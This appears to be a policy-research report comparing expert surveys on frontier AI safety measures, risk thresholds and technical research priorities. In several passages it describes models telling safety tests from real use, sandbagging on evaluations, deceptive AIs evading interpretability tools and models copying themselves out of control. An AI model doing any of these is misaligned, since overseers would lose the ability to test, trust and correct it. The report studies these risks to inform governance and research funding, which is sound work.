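When asked to pick their best combination of ten measures, 64% of respondents included third-party audits, compared with the 37% expected from random choice.

AI safety experts account for much of that lead. Of the 29 AI safety experts, 22 chose audits, compared with 27 of the 47 other respondents. Among those 47, audits were barely ahead of whistleblower protection (26), risk assessment before deployment (25) and risk assessment before development (24). Only two of the AI safety experts chose risk assessment before development. That difference between the groups is almost four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance even with 27 measures to compare. Yet the 2023 respondents, most of them from AI safety and governance, had given risk assessment before training a high score of 1.65. Both results make sense if AI safety experts think the practice is worthwhile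 but consider other measures more important.

Several measures ranked differently on the two questions. Prohibiting high-stakes uses ranked 24th of 27 by average agreement across the four risks, but it was the sixth most chosen. Information security rose from 21st to joint tenth. Advanced access for vetted researchers fell from fourth to 14th, and basic access fell from sixth to 15th.

Uuk and colleagues suggest that prohibitions work better alongside other measures, while researcher access adds less once other measures are in place. Researcher access plausibly adds less because third-party auditors would already have access to the model. Information security may have risen because more than a fifth of respondents answered "I don't know" when rating it, which lowered its agreement score. Of the 60 who gave an opinion on CBRN risks, 50 agreed that it would help. The second question also named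 no particular risk, so respondents could choose with the worst harms in mind. Uuk and colleagues warned that some changes might just reflect inconsistent answers to a long and complicated questionnaire.

### The experts' own doubts

Respondents wrote about 120 pages of comments, which the team summarised with some help from the AI model Claude Sonnet 3.5 and then reviewed. The summaries mostly use "many" or "several" instead of numbers, so they are better evidence of which worries exist than of how common they are.

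Experts commenting on audits wrote that there were no standard methods for evaluating models and that auditors had to be both independent and competent. Some thought that audits alone would not deal with complex or long-term risks, and some doubted that auditors would spot bias or slow-moving harm. Yet 79% expected audits to reduce bias. The instruction to assume good execution may explain part of this discrepancy, since respondents could rate audits highly and then use the comment box to say why good execution was unlikely.

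Supporters of incident reporting often cited aviation, where such systems have a good record. They wanted fast reports that included near misses. One expert feared that regulators would receive more information than they could handle. Some supporters stressed that companies would need clear processes and a reason to take part. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for outside assessment, proposes safe harbours as one such reason. A company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it could receive a reduced penalty.

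Respondents' main complaint about risk assessment before deployment was conflict of interest, because a developer that assesses its own model usually wants to release it. They also noted that nobody can foresee every risk.

Whistleblower protection depends heavily on details that the short description left open. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), existing laws tend to protect people only if they report on certain topics and through set channels. The laws also generally protect public employees better than private ones, though private companies build most frontier AI models. Extending protection to contractors could improve accountability, but developers might have to pay for new reporting channels.

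Although respondents had been told to assume enforcement, some proposed ways to provide it, including strict fines, liability for vendors and a tax on technology companies to fund outside safety work. Others suggested a government-run safety organisation funded by developers, and limits on open access to models above a certain level of risk.

### Why nearly everything counted as feasible

Uuk and colleagues report that at least 91% of experts considered each measure technically feasible. Experts most often doubted the feasibility of identity checks (9.3%), followed by unlearning (8.0%), sharing safety cases (6.7%) and risk assessment before development (6.3%).

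The team did not ask respondents to rate feasibility separately. Respondents could tick "not feasible" instead of rating a measure's effectiveness if they thought the science was too immature to carry it out robustly. The team counted everyone else as considering the measure feasible, including the quarter or more who answered "I don't know" about unlearning. Experts with moderate doubts about feasibility could express them only by giving up their effectiveness rating. The percentages also seem to be shares of ratings rather than of people, since one person in 76 is 1.3% but some measures have a figure of 0.7%.

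The comments on feasibility, which came from only 24 experts, were more sceptical. Those who discussed risk assessment before development broadly agreed that the methods were not yet mature, because developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Others called unlearning too new and worried that users could recover the removed abilities. The 91% figure therefore shows that few experts ruled a measure out, but it does not show that nearly all of them thought developers could do it now.

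The survey also included few people who would have to carry out the measures, as only six respondents worked in industry. The response rate was 12% among industry invitees, 27% among academics and 29% among people at nonprofits. In the 2023 survey, almost half of the respondents worked at frontier developers. Six more or fewer votes could change a result by only eight percentage points, but a larger industry group might have described practical problems that the other respondents didn't know about.

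One such problem is that a safeguard can make a model less useful. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how frontier developers handle this. They choose mitigations based on the likely attackers, the setting and the level of risk they will accept. They usually combine several and then test whether the combination works. An expert could call a measure technically feasible without considering any of this.

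### Evidence since 2024

Two of the leading measures, audits and pre-deployment risk assessment, depend on testing a model before its release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. Even a good auditor would face this problem, so the "well executed" assumption does not remove it. Respondents in August 2024 may have rated both measures more highly than they would today.

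Developers' own risk assessments also fall far short of the ideal that respondents imagined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety frameworks of 12 companies, and the median score for identifying risks was 16%. None of the companies published estimates of how probable or severe the risks were.

There is still little direct evidence of how much the measures reduce harm. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes better techniques for training and monitoring models, but notes that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. For example, specialists in AI and biology at a meeting convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said it was difficult to measure how much AI adds to anyone's biological abilities, and therefore to design safeguards that stay valid as models improve. They favoured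 layers of defence, including model safeguards, access controls and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

In a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the experts' estimates fell close to the original level, according to a summary titled *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*.

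That result fits the high CBRN ratings for filtering and similar safeguards, and it also estimates the size of the effect, which an agreement scale cannot measure. But DNA screening was not among the 27 measures, because Uuk and colleagues asked only about what AI developers could do, and the combined forecast cannot be used to work out how much of the reduction would come from the AI safeguards. The forecasters also underestimated the pace of AI. They expected the hypothetical abilities no earlier than 2030, but models had already reached some of them when the study came out.

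## Where do experts disagree about thresholds for advanced AI?

A threshold marks how dangerous a model can be before its developer should restrict it or pause work on it. In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues, a team from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD's AI unit and the University of Oxford, asked 166 experts how to set thresholds, and they published the results in August 2025. Most respondents wanted outsiders to be able to check whether a model has crossed a threshold, and few wanted companies to set thresholds alone. Respondents disagreed about using training compute (the number of computing operations used to train a model), pausing development, setting separate thresholds for open models, and how to justify a particular threshold.

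*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that 16 companies committed at a 2024 summit in South Korea to define the points at which severe risks would become intolerable. The commitment let the companies choose what to measure and where to set the thresholds.

### Four kinds of threshold

The survey team defined four kinds of threshold, which differ in what someone has to measure:

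- A training compute threshold is a number of computing operations. The EU AI Act's 10²⁵ operations is an example.
- A capability threshold describes what a model can do and which safeguards would be adequate for it. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help.
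- A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. US aviation guidance says that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.
- A red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. One example comes from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, in which Western and Chinese scientists proposed that no AI should be capable of copying or improving itself unless a human explicitly approves and helps.

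Compute thresholds are the easiest to measure, since a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but they are the least informative about harm. Koessler and colleagues call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk. Risk thresholds address harm directly, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using compute as a first filter and capability thresholds as the main trigger for safety measures, with risk thresholds helping to decide where to set the capability thresholds. A developer would choose an acceptable probability of some harm, map the steps that lead from a model's abilities to that harm, and work back to the level of ability at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit.

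Several survey statements closely follow this scheme, which Schuett co-wrote. Two partners in the project had also drafted papers on thresholds: the one by Koessler and colleagues, and Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Respondents were therefore partly rating the organisers' own proposals. They gave more support to using capability thresholds to decide when a model needs more safeguards (1.21 on a scale from −2 to 2) than to using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds (0.56).

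### The survey and the public consultation

About 44% of the 379 invited experts took part, after three deadline extensions. The survey grouped its 98 statements under 13 questions, such as who should set thresholds and how many there should be. All the statements were optional, so the number of answers fell by more than a quarter between the first questions and the last. People who dislike thresholds had more reason to give up early, so the later answers, including those on what companies should do after exceeding a threshold, may come from a group more favorable to thresholds.

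Of the respondents who described themselves at the end of the survey, 26% worked in academia, 24% in the public sector, 22% in the private sector and 21% in civil society. About a third lived outside the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Canada.

The OECD also ran a public consultation on its website between July and October 2024, and 45 people responded. They wrote answers to six open questions, listed in *Public consultation on AI risk thresholds*, rather than rating statements. At least three of them also took the expert survey. The publications they recommended most often were the two papers by the project's partners, so the consultation was not a fully independent check on the survey.

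### Agreement on outside checks

The highest score, 1.56, went to the statement that external actors should be able to verify whether a model has exceeded a threshold. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54. Respondents also worried that companies might play down risks to stay below a threshold, intentionally or not (1.44).

These worries fit with their answers on who should set thresholds:

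| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

Respondents were much more opposed to companies setting thresholds alone than to governments doing so. Even a joint arrangement, in which governments set outer limits and companies set their own thresholds within them, scored close to zero. The panels were popular, but the statement about them did not specify who would choose the members or what would happen if the members disagreed. Respondents wanted input from academic institutions (1.43) more than from the people most affected by the risks (1.04) or the general public (0.66).

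They also rejected a single threshold for unacceptable risks (−0.67) and a single compute threshold (−0.53). They supported an upper limit on risk (1.25), but wanted separate limits for different kinds of harm, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

### The split over training compute

Schuett and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the answers. It was highest, at 0.97, for the statement that some thresholds should use training compute, which had a mean of 0.28. The standard deviation would be 1 if half the respondents somewhat agreed and half somewhat disagreed, and 2 if half strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed. Opinion on compute was therefore divided, but most respondents were not at opposite extremes.

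Respondents agreed more strongly that compute thresholds should not determine on their own whether a system poses unacceptable risks (a score of 1.20) than that they should be used to pick out systems for further scrutiny (0.68). Requiring extra risk assessments when a model exceeds a threshold scored 0.97. That is higher than support for having compute thresholds at all, which makes sense because someone who dislikes a threshold can still think that crossing it should have consequences.

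In the consultation, 19 people said that compute tracks a model's capabilities, which lets regulators act before the model is released. Another 25 objected that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 said that any fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. While 26 people wanted compute thresholds used alongside other types of threshold, only three considered them sufficient alone, and four strongly opposed them.

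Later work has strengthened both sides of this argument. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, called training compute the best available proxy for a model's capability before deployment, partly because outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets. It also found that the link between training compute and capability has weakened, since models can now gain ability by doing more computation while they answer a question. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an example in which an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons for longer or tries many answers. The second model would fall below the EU threshold.

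The compute threshold can also cover too many models. Erben and colleagues recommended using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Survey respondents had strongly agreed (1.47) that thresholds need periodic updates, though frequent changes make it harder for companies to plan.

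### When to pause development

The second-highest standard deviation, 0.958, was for using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development. Another 21.7% of answers to this statement were neutral. Support for a pause depended heavily on the circumstances:

| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Use capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| Pause if a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company cannot put adequate safeguards in place | 0.83 |
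| Use red lines to decide whether to pause development | 0.93 |
| Pause if a model crosses a red line | 1.27 |

Reaching a capability threshold normally leads to more safeguards, so a respondent could reasonably see a pause as a last resort. There are fewer alternatives to a pause at a red line, which by definition no safeguard makes acceptable to cross. But respondents did not have to agree on which capabilities should be red lines, and they agreed (1.13) that it was still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given capability level.

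Another difficulty is that a company can pause some work and continue the rest, an option that none of the survey's statements described. OpenAI did this with its Astra model in 2026. In August it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, so it paused internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It had delayed parts of the model's development and release but judged the strengthened safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI had also written the threshold itself, though it planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

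### Open models and the basis for a threshold

Respondents were almost as divided (standard deviation 0.945) over separate thresholds for open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are broadly available. One argument for treating these models differently is that users can retrain them, and Ansari notes that retraining can remove controls built into the model. However, the statement did not specify whether the separate thresholds should be stricter, so someone who wanted to protect open models from heavy regulation could also have agreed with it.

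Respondents agreed that thresholds should rest on explicit arguments (a score of 1.42) but had no clear favourite among the methods for justifying them. For risk thresholds, relying on expert opinion scored 0.63, adapting thresholds from other dangerous industries 0.61, weighing costs against benefits 0.59, and using the risks that people accept in everyday activities such as driving −0.02. There was more agreement on how to justify capability thresholds. Basing them on threat models, which describe how harm could come about, scored 1.05, while basing them on studies of how much an AI system improves people's performance scored 0.61.

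Better data would settle only part of this disagreement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, a summary of a later expert meeting published on the OECD's website, reports that it is difficult to set precise probabilities for AI, as aviation does, because AI systems keep changing and there are few records of past incidents. Some participants replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing its thresholds, but they acknowledged that any threshold includes a value judgement about how safe is safe enough. A regulator with perfect risk estimates would still have to decide how much risk the benefits justify and who should bear it.

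### The private-sector gap

Respondents from the private sector differed from the others on several statements. These five had the largest reported gaps:

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Use compute thresholds to identify systems that need further scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Set separate thresholds for open models | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
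| Limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 0.67 | 1.45 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |

The private-sector average was on the opposite side of neutral from everyone else's on compute and open models. Both groups agreed with notification, but the private sector did so less strongly. By contrast, Schuett and colleagues found in 2023 that overall agreement was highest among developers' staff, but they found no significant differences between sectors on any single practice.

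Commercial interest is one possible explanation. A compute threshold can trigger scrutiny regardless of what a company thinks of its own model, whereas companies usually run the tests behind a capability threshold themselves. Another possible explanation is that people who build AI systems know more about how loosely compute tracks danger. The survey provides no way to distinguish between these explanations. The "private sector" group also extends beyond frontier developers. The respondents who agreed to be named included people at IBM, the consultancy PwC and smaller firms, as well as Google and Microsoft.

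The gap comes from a small sample. About 25 people said they worked in the private sector, and the comparison seems to have included even fewer of them. To three decimals, all five private-sector averages are multiples of 1/12, and the other group's averages are multiples of 1/33. Groups of 12 and 33 would produce this pattern. They may be that small because the team compared only people who gave an opinion on every statement. Groups of 24 and 66 could also produce the pattern, but the reported confidence intervals would then imply more varied answers than the team found on any statement.

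The confidence interval for the compute gap appears to be misprinted. It runs from −0.148 to −0.43, which excludes the gap itself (−0.955), so the first number is probably −1.48. If so, the gap is about 3.6 standard errors from zero and unlikely to be due to chance, even with 98 statements compared. The notification gap, at about 3.1 standard errors, is weaker evidence because the team did not correct for the number of comparisons.

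### Why this survey found more disagreement

In the 2023 survey, respondents could support every practice at once, and every average was positive. In the threshold survey, at least seven statements had a negative average, largely because the statements offered competing answers. For example, a respondent could not consistently want both companies alone and a stakeholder panel to set the same threshold. The team also asked who should decide, how many thresholds there should be and on what basis, which general statements about good practice leave open.

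Scores fell when statements specified details such as who qualifies as an auditor. Third-party model audits scored 1.80 in 2023, when the statement left this open. In the threshold survey, verification by accredited third parties scored 1.28, but verification by "unaccredited or accredited" auditors scored only 0.46. The statements also differed in other ways, and the second survey reached a broader group of people, so the added detail cannot explain the whole difference. Researchers would have to put the same statements to both groups to separate the effect of the statements from that of the respondents.

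Some of the new statements were also hard to interpret. "Future-proof" could mean that a threshold stays valid as technology changes or that it is updated often, and the team meant the second. Some respondents objected to the focus on individual models, which neglects risks from larger systems and from interactions between AI systems. Four thought that the fixed answer options restricted people who rejected the survey's assumptions.

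The team did not ask whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI, and it acknowledged that the questionnaire may have implied that they are. Someone who would prefer no thresholds could still agree that any threshold should be verifiable and enforceable. Some participants questioned the whole approach in written comments, mainly because they thought the methods for measuring risk and capability were too weak, but it is unclear from the ratings how many others agreed.

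## Which technical research do specialists put first?

When asked which technical work is most promising, specialists put better tests for dangerous abilities at or near the top. Respondents to the thresholds survey agreed that weak testing methods make capability thresholds hard to set. Specialists also consider it very important to protect AI systems from theft and sabotage, but they doubt that a modest grant would achieve much there. They have ranked theoretical work last.

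### How to score 105 research areas

The most detailed ranking comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who ran their survey between December 2024 and March 2025. Their list had 105 research areas in 20 categories. The 53 respondents chose the categories they knew, and each rated about ten areas within them on average.

Respondents rated two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce severe harm, which the team defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million more over two years would bring measurable progress.

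The team multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score. The top area, forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models get larger, averaged 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, giving it a score of 21.25 out of 25. An area would score 9 if everyone were neutral on both statements, and 16 if everyone agreed with both, but not strongly. Of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank, 67 scored at least 9 and 19 scored at least 16.

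The score doesn't measure risk reduced per dollar, because the first statement is about solving a problem completely, while the second is about the progress that $10 million could buy, which may be far short of a solution. The team also didn't ask how much money each area already received.

### Tests and monitoring at the top

The table shows the ten highest scores, with the number of ratings in brackets.

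| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models scale | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | CBRN evaluations | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing models for deception, scheming, persuasion and situational awareness | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
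| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting and addressing hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Measuring how AI agents behave in groups | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of systems with several agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9 | Quantifying cyber threats from advanced models | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

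The team counts six of the ten areas as work on better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Three of the areas involve agents, which are models that carry out long tasks, such as writing and running code, without constant supervision. Research on hidden abilities deals partly with "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it could. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers can benefit from understating a model's abilities, because a weaker model may face fewer regulatory requirements. They think this may give major companies a reason to underinvest in the problem.

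In the comments, one respondent worried that research on forecasting abilities would also help people build more capable models, which could cancel out the safety benefit. Others noted that tools for monitoring agents resemble tools for surveillance, and wanted funders to favour monitoring outside direct government control. Another concern was that researchers looking for hidden abilities may find only the ones they already suspect.

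The team wrote that its results corroborate the near-unanimous support for dangerous capability evaluations in the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues. The two findings are compatible but concern different questions. The 2023 respondents said that developers should run such tests, but someone can believe that and still think the next $10 million for research should go elsewhere.

### Important work that $10 million may not move

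Some areas scored high on importance and much lower on tractability, and most of them involve security.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| Supply chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 1.57 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| Stopping a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
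| Securing model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 1.14 |

Access control limits which people and programs can reach a model's weights. Supply chain integrity means checking that nobody has tampered with the hardware and software used to build and run a model. Confidential computing runs a model inside protected hardware that keeps its weights secret during use.

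O'Brien and colleagues concluded that these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. That follows if respondents thought $10 million was too little, but they may have thought that money wasn't the main obstacle. For example, a developer may already know how to restrict access to its weights but avoid doing so because it slows down its own researchers, and a larger research grant wouldn't solve that. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

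### Why theory ranked low

The three lowest scores, from 4.67 to 6.67, went to theoretical work on why neural networks learn as well as they do, including how training algorithms favour some solutions over others. Only three people rated each area, and on average they doubted the work would do much to prevent severe harm.

Theory aimed directly at safety did better but still fell in the lower half. Its six areas ranked between 45th and 72nd, with 10 to 12 people rating each. They include formal verification, mathematically proving that a system has a certain property, and embedded agency, the study of how an agent can reason about a world it is part of. The two-year horizon counts against work like this, but its importance ratings were also lower than those of most of the top areas.

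The best-placed of the six, designing AI systems that engineers can verify are safe, divided respondents more than any other area in the survey. Its 12 tractability ratings averaged 3.33, close to neutral, with a variance (a measure of spread) of 2.97. If half the group had strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed, the variance would have been 4.36. Some respondents thought $10 million would achieve a lot, and others thought it would achieve very little. A funder who goes by averages would pass over this area, but one who thinks the optimists may know something the others don't might support it.

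Theory did better when it was about testing. "Theoretical foundations for evaluation" came 24th, and respondents on average agreed that it was important (4.07).

### How one answer changes the ranking

Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three strongly agreed that it was important. The table shows what would have happened if one of them had answered differently.

| The third person's answer | Importance | Promise | Rank |
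|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree (actual) | 5.00 | 21.25 | 1st |
| Agree | 4.67 | 19.83 | 3rd |
| Neutral | 4.33 | 18.42 | 6th |
| Disagree | 4.00 | 17.00 | joint 14th |
| Strongly disagree | 3.67 | 15.58 | 23rd |

If one person who rated the top-ranked area had answered "agree" instead of "strongly agree", its score would have been 1.42 points lower and it would no longer have ranked first. The same change by one of the 16 people who rated hidden abilities would have lowered that area's score by only 0.27 points.

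Different people also rated different areas, so the ranking partly reflects how readily each small group chose "strongly agree". All six areas on interactions between AI agents ranked 18th or higher, which O'Brien and colleagues took as a sign of growing concern. But at most seven people rated each area, and because respondents chose whole categories, they were probably mostly the same people, which makes the six results closer to one finding than to six. Managing conflicts between values ranked tenth, but only four people rated it.

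Experts were also rating their own fields, since the team mainly invited people who had written key papers. People tend to choose a field because they think it matters, and some would benefit from more funding for it. The survey was anonymous, so the team couldn't check whether this biased the ratings. The bias can't have been universal, though, because the people who chose to rate deep learning theory gave it the lowest scores in the survey, and ten people rated reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's judgements help train another, at only 8.68.

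The team dropped 29 areas because too few respondents chose to rate them, so their absence doesn't mean that respondents considered them a low priority. The dropped areas include everything under fairness, privacy, ethics, accountability and the safety of systems other than language models, as well as evaluations of how well AI can automate AI research. Accountability included methods for auditing AI systems, so the survey has no ranking for research behind one of the measures that Uuk and colleagues' respondents favoured most.

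Some of the team's summaries don't match its figures. It says its 15 "most promising" areas are those averaging at least 4 on both questions, but it listed the 15 with the highest scores. Two of those have tractability below 4, and two areas that meet the standard are missing, including one on accommodating several value systems. The team also advises funders to support "scalable oversight tools", citing high promise and strong consensus. That advice fits the ranking if it refers to monitoring agents, but the five areas in the category called scalable oversight ranked 32nd, 43rd, 47th, 63rd and 69th. That category covers ways to supervise AI on tasks too hard for people to check directly.

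Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues consider this a strong signal, but the threshold was easy to meet because the average respondent rated about ten areas, mostly in fields they chose.

The result for hidden abilities is the best supported, with the most ratings and the least disagreement. The published average and variance for tractability imply that all 16 raters agreed or strongly agreed that $10 million would bring progress. By the same reasoning, 15 of them agreed that the area was important and one was neutral. Research on evaluation methods, which ranked 14th, also had unusually many raters (14 or 15) and little disagreement. Respondents suggested borrowing techniques from experimental psychology, such as checking that a test measures what its designers intend.

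### What alignment researchers think of their field

A year earlier, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, asked roughly 125 alignment researchers about broader lines of research. The three work at AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research. They recruited almost all respondents through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, and promised a $40 donation to charity for each eligible response.

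These respondents were younger and less established than people who had written key papers. Most were under 30, and about 60% had been in the field for less than two years, though 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. The donations total $3,720, which covers 93 people at $40 each, so about a quarter of the sample may not have met the eligibility rules.

Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). They were less enthusiastic about methods for correcting current models, such as further training to remove deceptive behaviour, and less still about using AI to solve alignment. They were least enthusiastic about theory, including provably safe designs and corrigibility (making an AI that accepts correction).

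Berg and colleagues suspected that evaluations and interpretability were popular because researchers can make visible, prestigious progress in them quickly. They didn't ask respondents for their reasons, so this is a guess, and AE Studio has a stake in it because it specialises in what it calls neglected approaches. But it points to a possible bias in the later ranking. O'Brien's team asked whether funding would bring "measurable" progress within two years, which favoured fields where progress is easy to measure, such as testing.

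Respondents also rated each statement twice, first for themselves and then as they thought the community would. Their guesses about the community were accurate on research directions but poor on several other subjects.

| Subject | Respondents' own view | Their guess about colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Research directions | Evaluations and interpretability first, theory last | Much the same |
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | Most expect it |
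| Advancing AI while doing alignment research | Compatible | Incompatible |
| Significant alignment progress before AGI | Fairly hopeful | Less hopeful |

Alignment researchers may have guessed the order of research directions well because they can see what organisations fund and publish. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a parallel survey that supports this explanation. About 250 members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk and other threats to humanity's survival, but guessed that their community would rate those threats highest. Their guesses matched the movement's funding better than its members' opinions. If alignment researchers also judge opinion by funding, their accuracy shows that funding and opinion agree in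 their field, but not that either is right.

### Is the field on course?

Respondents generally disagreed that alignment research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, and they doubted that existing research covered the range of plausible approaches. AE Studio later said that fewer than one in ten thought current methods would succeed. It called the respondents "top alignment researchers", a generous description because the group was recruited mostly through a forum post.

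Berg and colleagues took these answers as support for trying neglected approaches. The doubts about coverage do point that way, but the answer about being on track is harder to interpret. Someone who gave it might want more people working on the existing approaches, or more time. More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. The group may have been both hopeful and pessimistic because many expected significant progress but doubted that it would amount to a full solution.

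A small poll from 2026 raises doubts about interpretability, one of the favourites. For *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*, CaML, a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers, then put the same statements and one more to users of an online forum. Among forum voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will evade interpretability tools. The panel's answers varied widely and averaged 0.4 on a scale from −5 to 5. One panellist thought evasion was likely only if developers trained a model hard against the tools or gave it great influence over training.

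Neither group represents alignment researchers well. About five of the 14 panellists worked mainly on animal welfare or the possible sentience of AI, according to a commenter, and anyone on the forum could vote. A person could also agree with the statement and still want more interpretability research because current tools are too easy to evade.

In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews, a handful of participants said that people in AI safety spend too much time thinking about how their work will have an impact.

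### Security priorities in 2026

*AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), an agenda from the research organisation RAND, the security company Irregular and others, presents two lists of ten priorities, one by importance and one by cost-effectiveness. Cost-effectiveness combines importance with the effort required and how much others are already addressing the area. After interviews with senior experts, the team held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored a list of possible priorities. Seven more experts judged how hard each one would be to carry out.

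Unlike the promise score, this design takes existing work into account and uses different people to judge difficulty, so someone who cares about an area can't raise both halves of its score. But the groups were very small. Many participants work in AI security and may overestimate how much the whole subject matters, though this should have less effect on how they rank areas within it.

In Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), the most cost-effective priorities differ a good deal from the most important ones. The most cost-effective are basic tools that the field lacks, such as shared resources, protocols for assessing security and practices for responding to incidents. The most important priorities tend to need large institutions or deep technical research, and many are also among the hardest to carry out. They include partnerships between frontier developers, security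 organisations and governments, and methods that would let confidential computing spread widely.

The lists differ because dividing importance by effort favours small projects. Suppose a small team could write a good incident response guide in a year, while a partnership between governments and developers would take hundreds of people five years. The guide could rank higher on cost-effectiveness even if the partnership would prevent far more harm. A foundation with a few million dollars would do well to start with the guide. A government could pay for both, but if it used only the cost-effectiveness list, it might never start the partnership.

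Few people work on these problems. The essay *the ai infrastructure security shortlist*, which argues for more such work, estimates that about 120 people have helped advance AI infrastructure security with catastrophic risks in mind, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full time. This is one author's rough figure, but if it is about right, a lack of trained people may limit progress as much as a lack of money.

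### Where the rankings agree and what has changed

Specialists rated evaluations highly in 2024 and again in the 2025 ranking, although the two teams recruited participants and divided up the field in different ways. Assessment protocols then appeared among the most cost-effective security priorities in 2026. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers evaluations in its opening chapter, on risk assessment. Models' growing ability to tell safety tests from real use has since strengthened the case for research on hidden abilities and situational awareness. Funding only more tests of the existing kind would leave out this research.

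The priority of interpretability is less clear. It was a joint favourite in 2024, but the 2025 survey split it into smaller areas that ranked very differently. Checking whether interpretability methods are reliable and useful came 13th, with a score of 17.50. Feature and circuit analysis, which looks for the parts of a model that represent particular concepts or carry out particular steps, came 60th with 10.86, and its seven raters disagreed sharply about its importance.

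Later work gave the sceptics some support. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a Google DeepMind report of negative results on practical tasks for sparse autoencoders, a leading tool for finding such features. The team then gave the method a lower priority. The same list includes two newer papers from the company on how interpretability could be useful in practice, so it continued to work in the field but in a different direction.

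Forecasting new abilities, the top area in 2025, has become harder because models now also improve by computing for longer while they answer. The survey described this area as predicting what happens "as models scale", but a forecast based only on the size of a model or its training run misses those gains. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, which was released while their survey was open, had already raised new problems.

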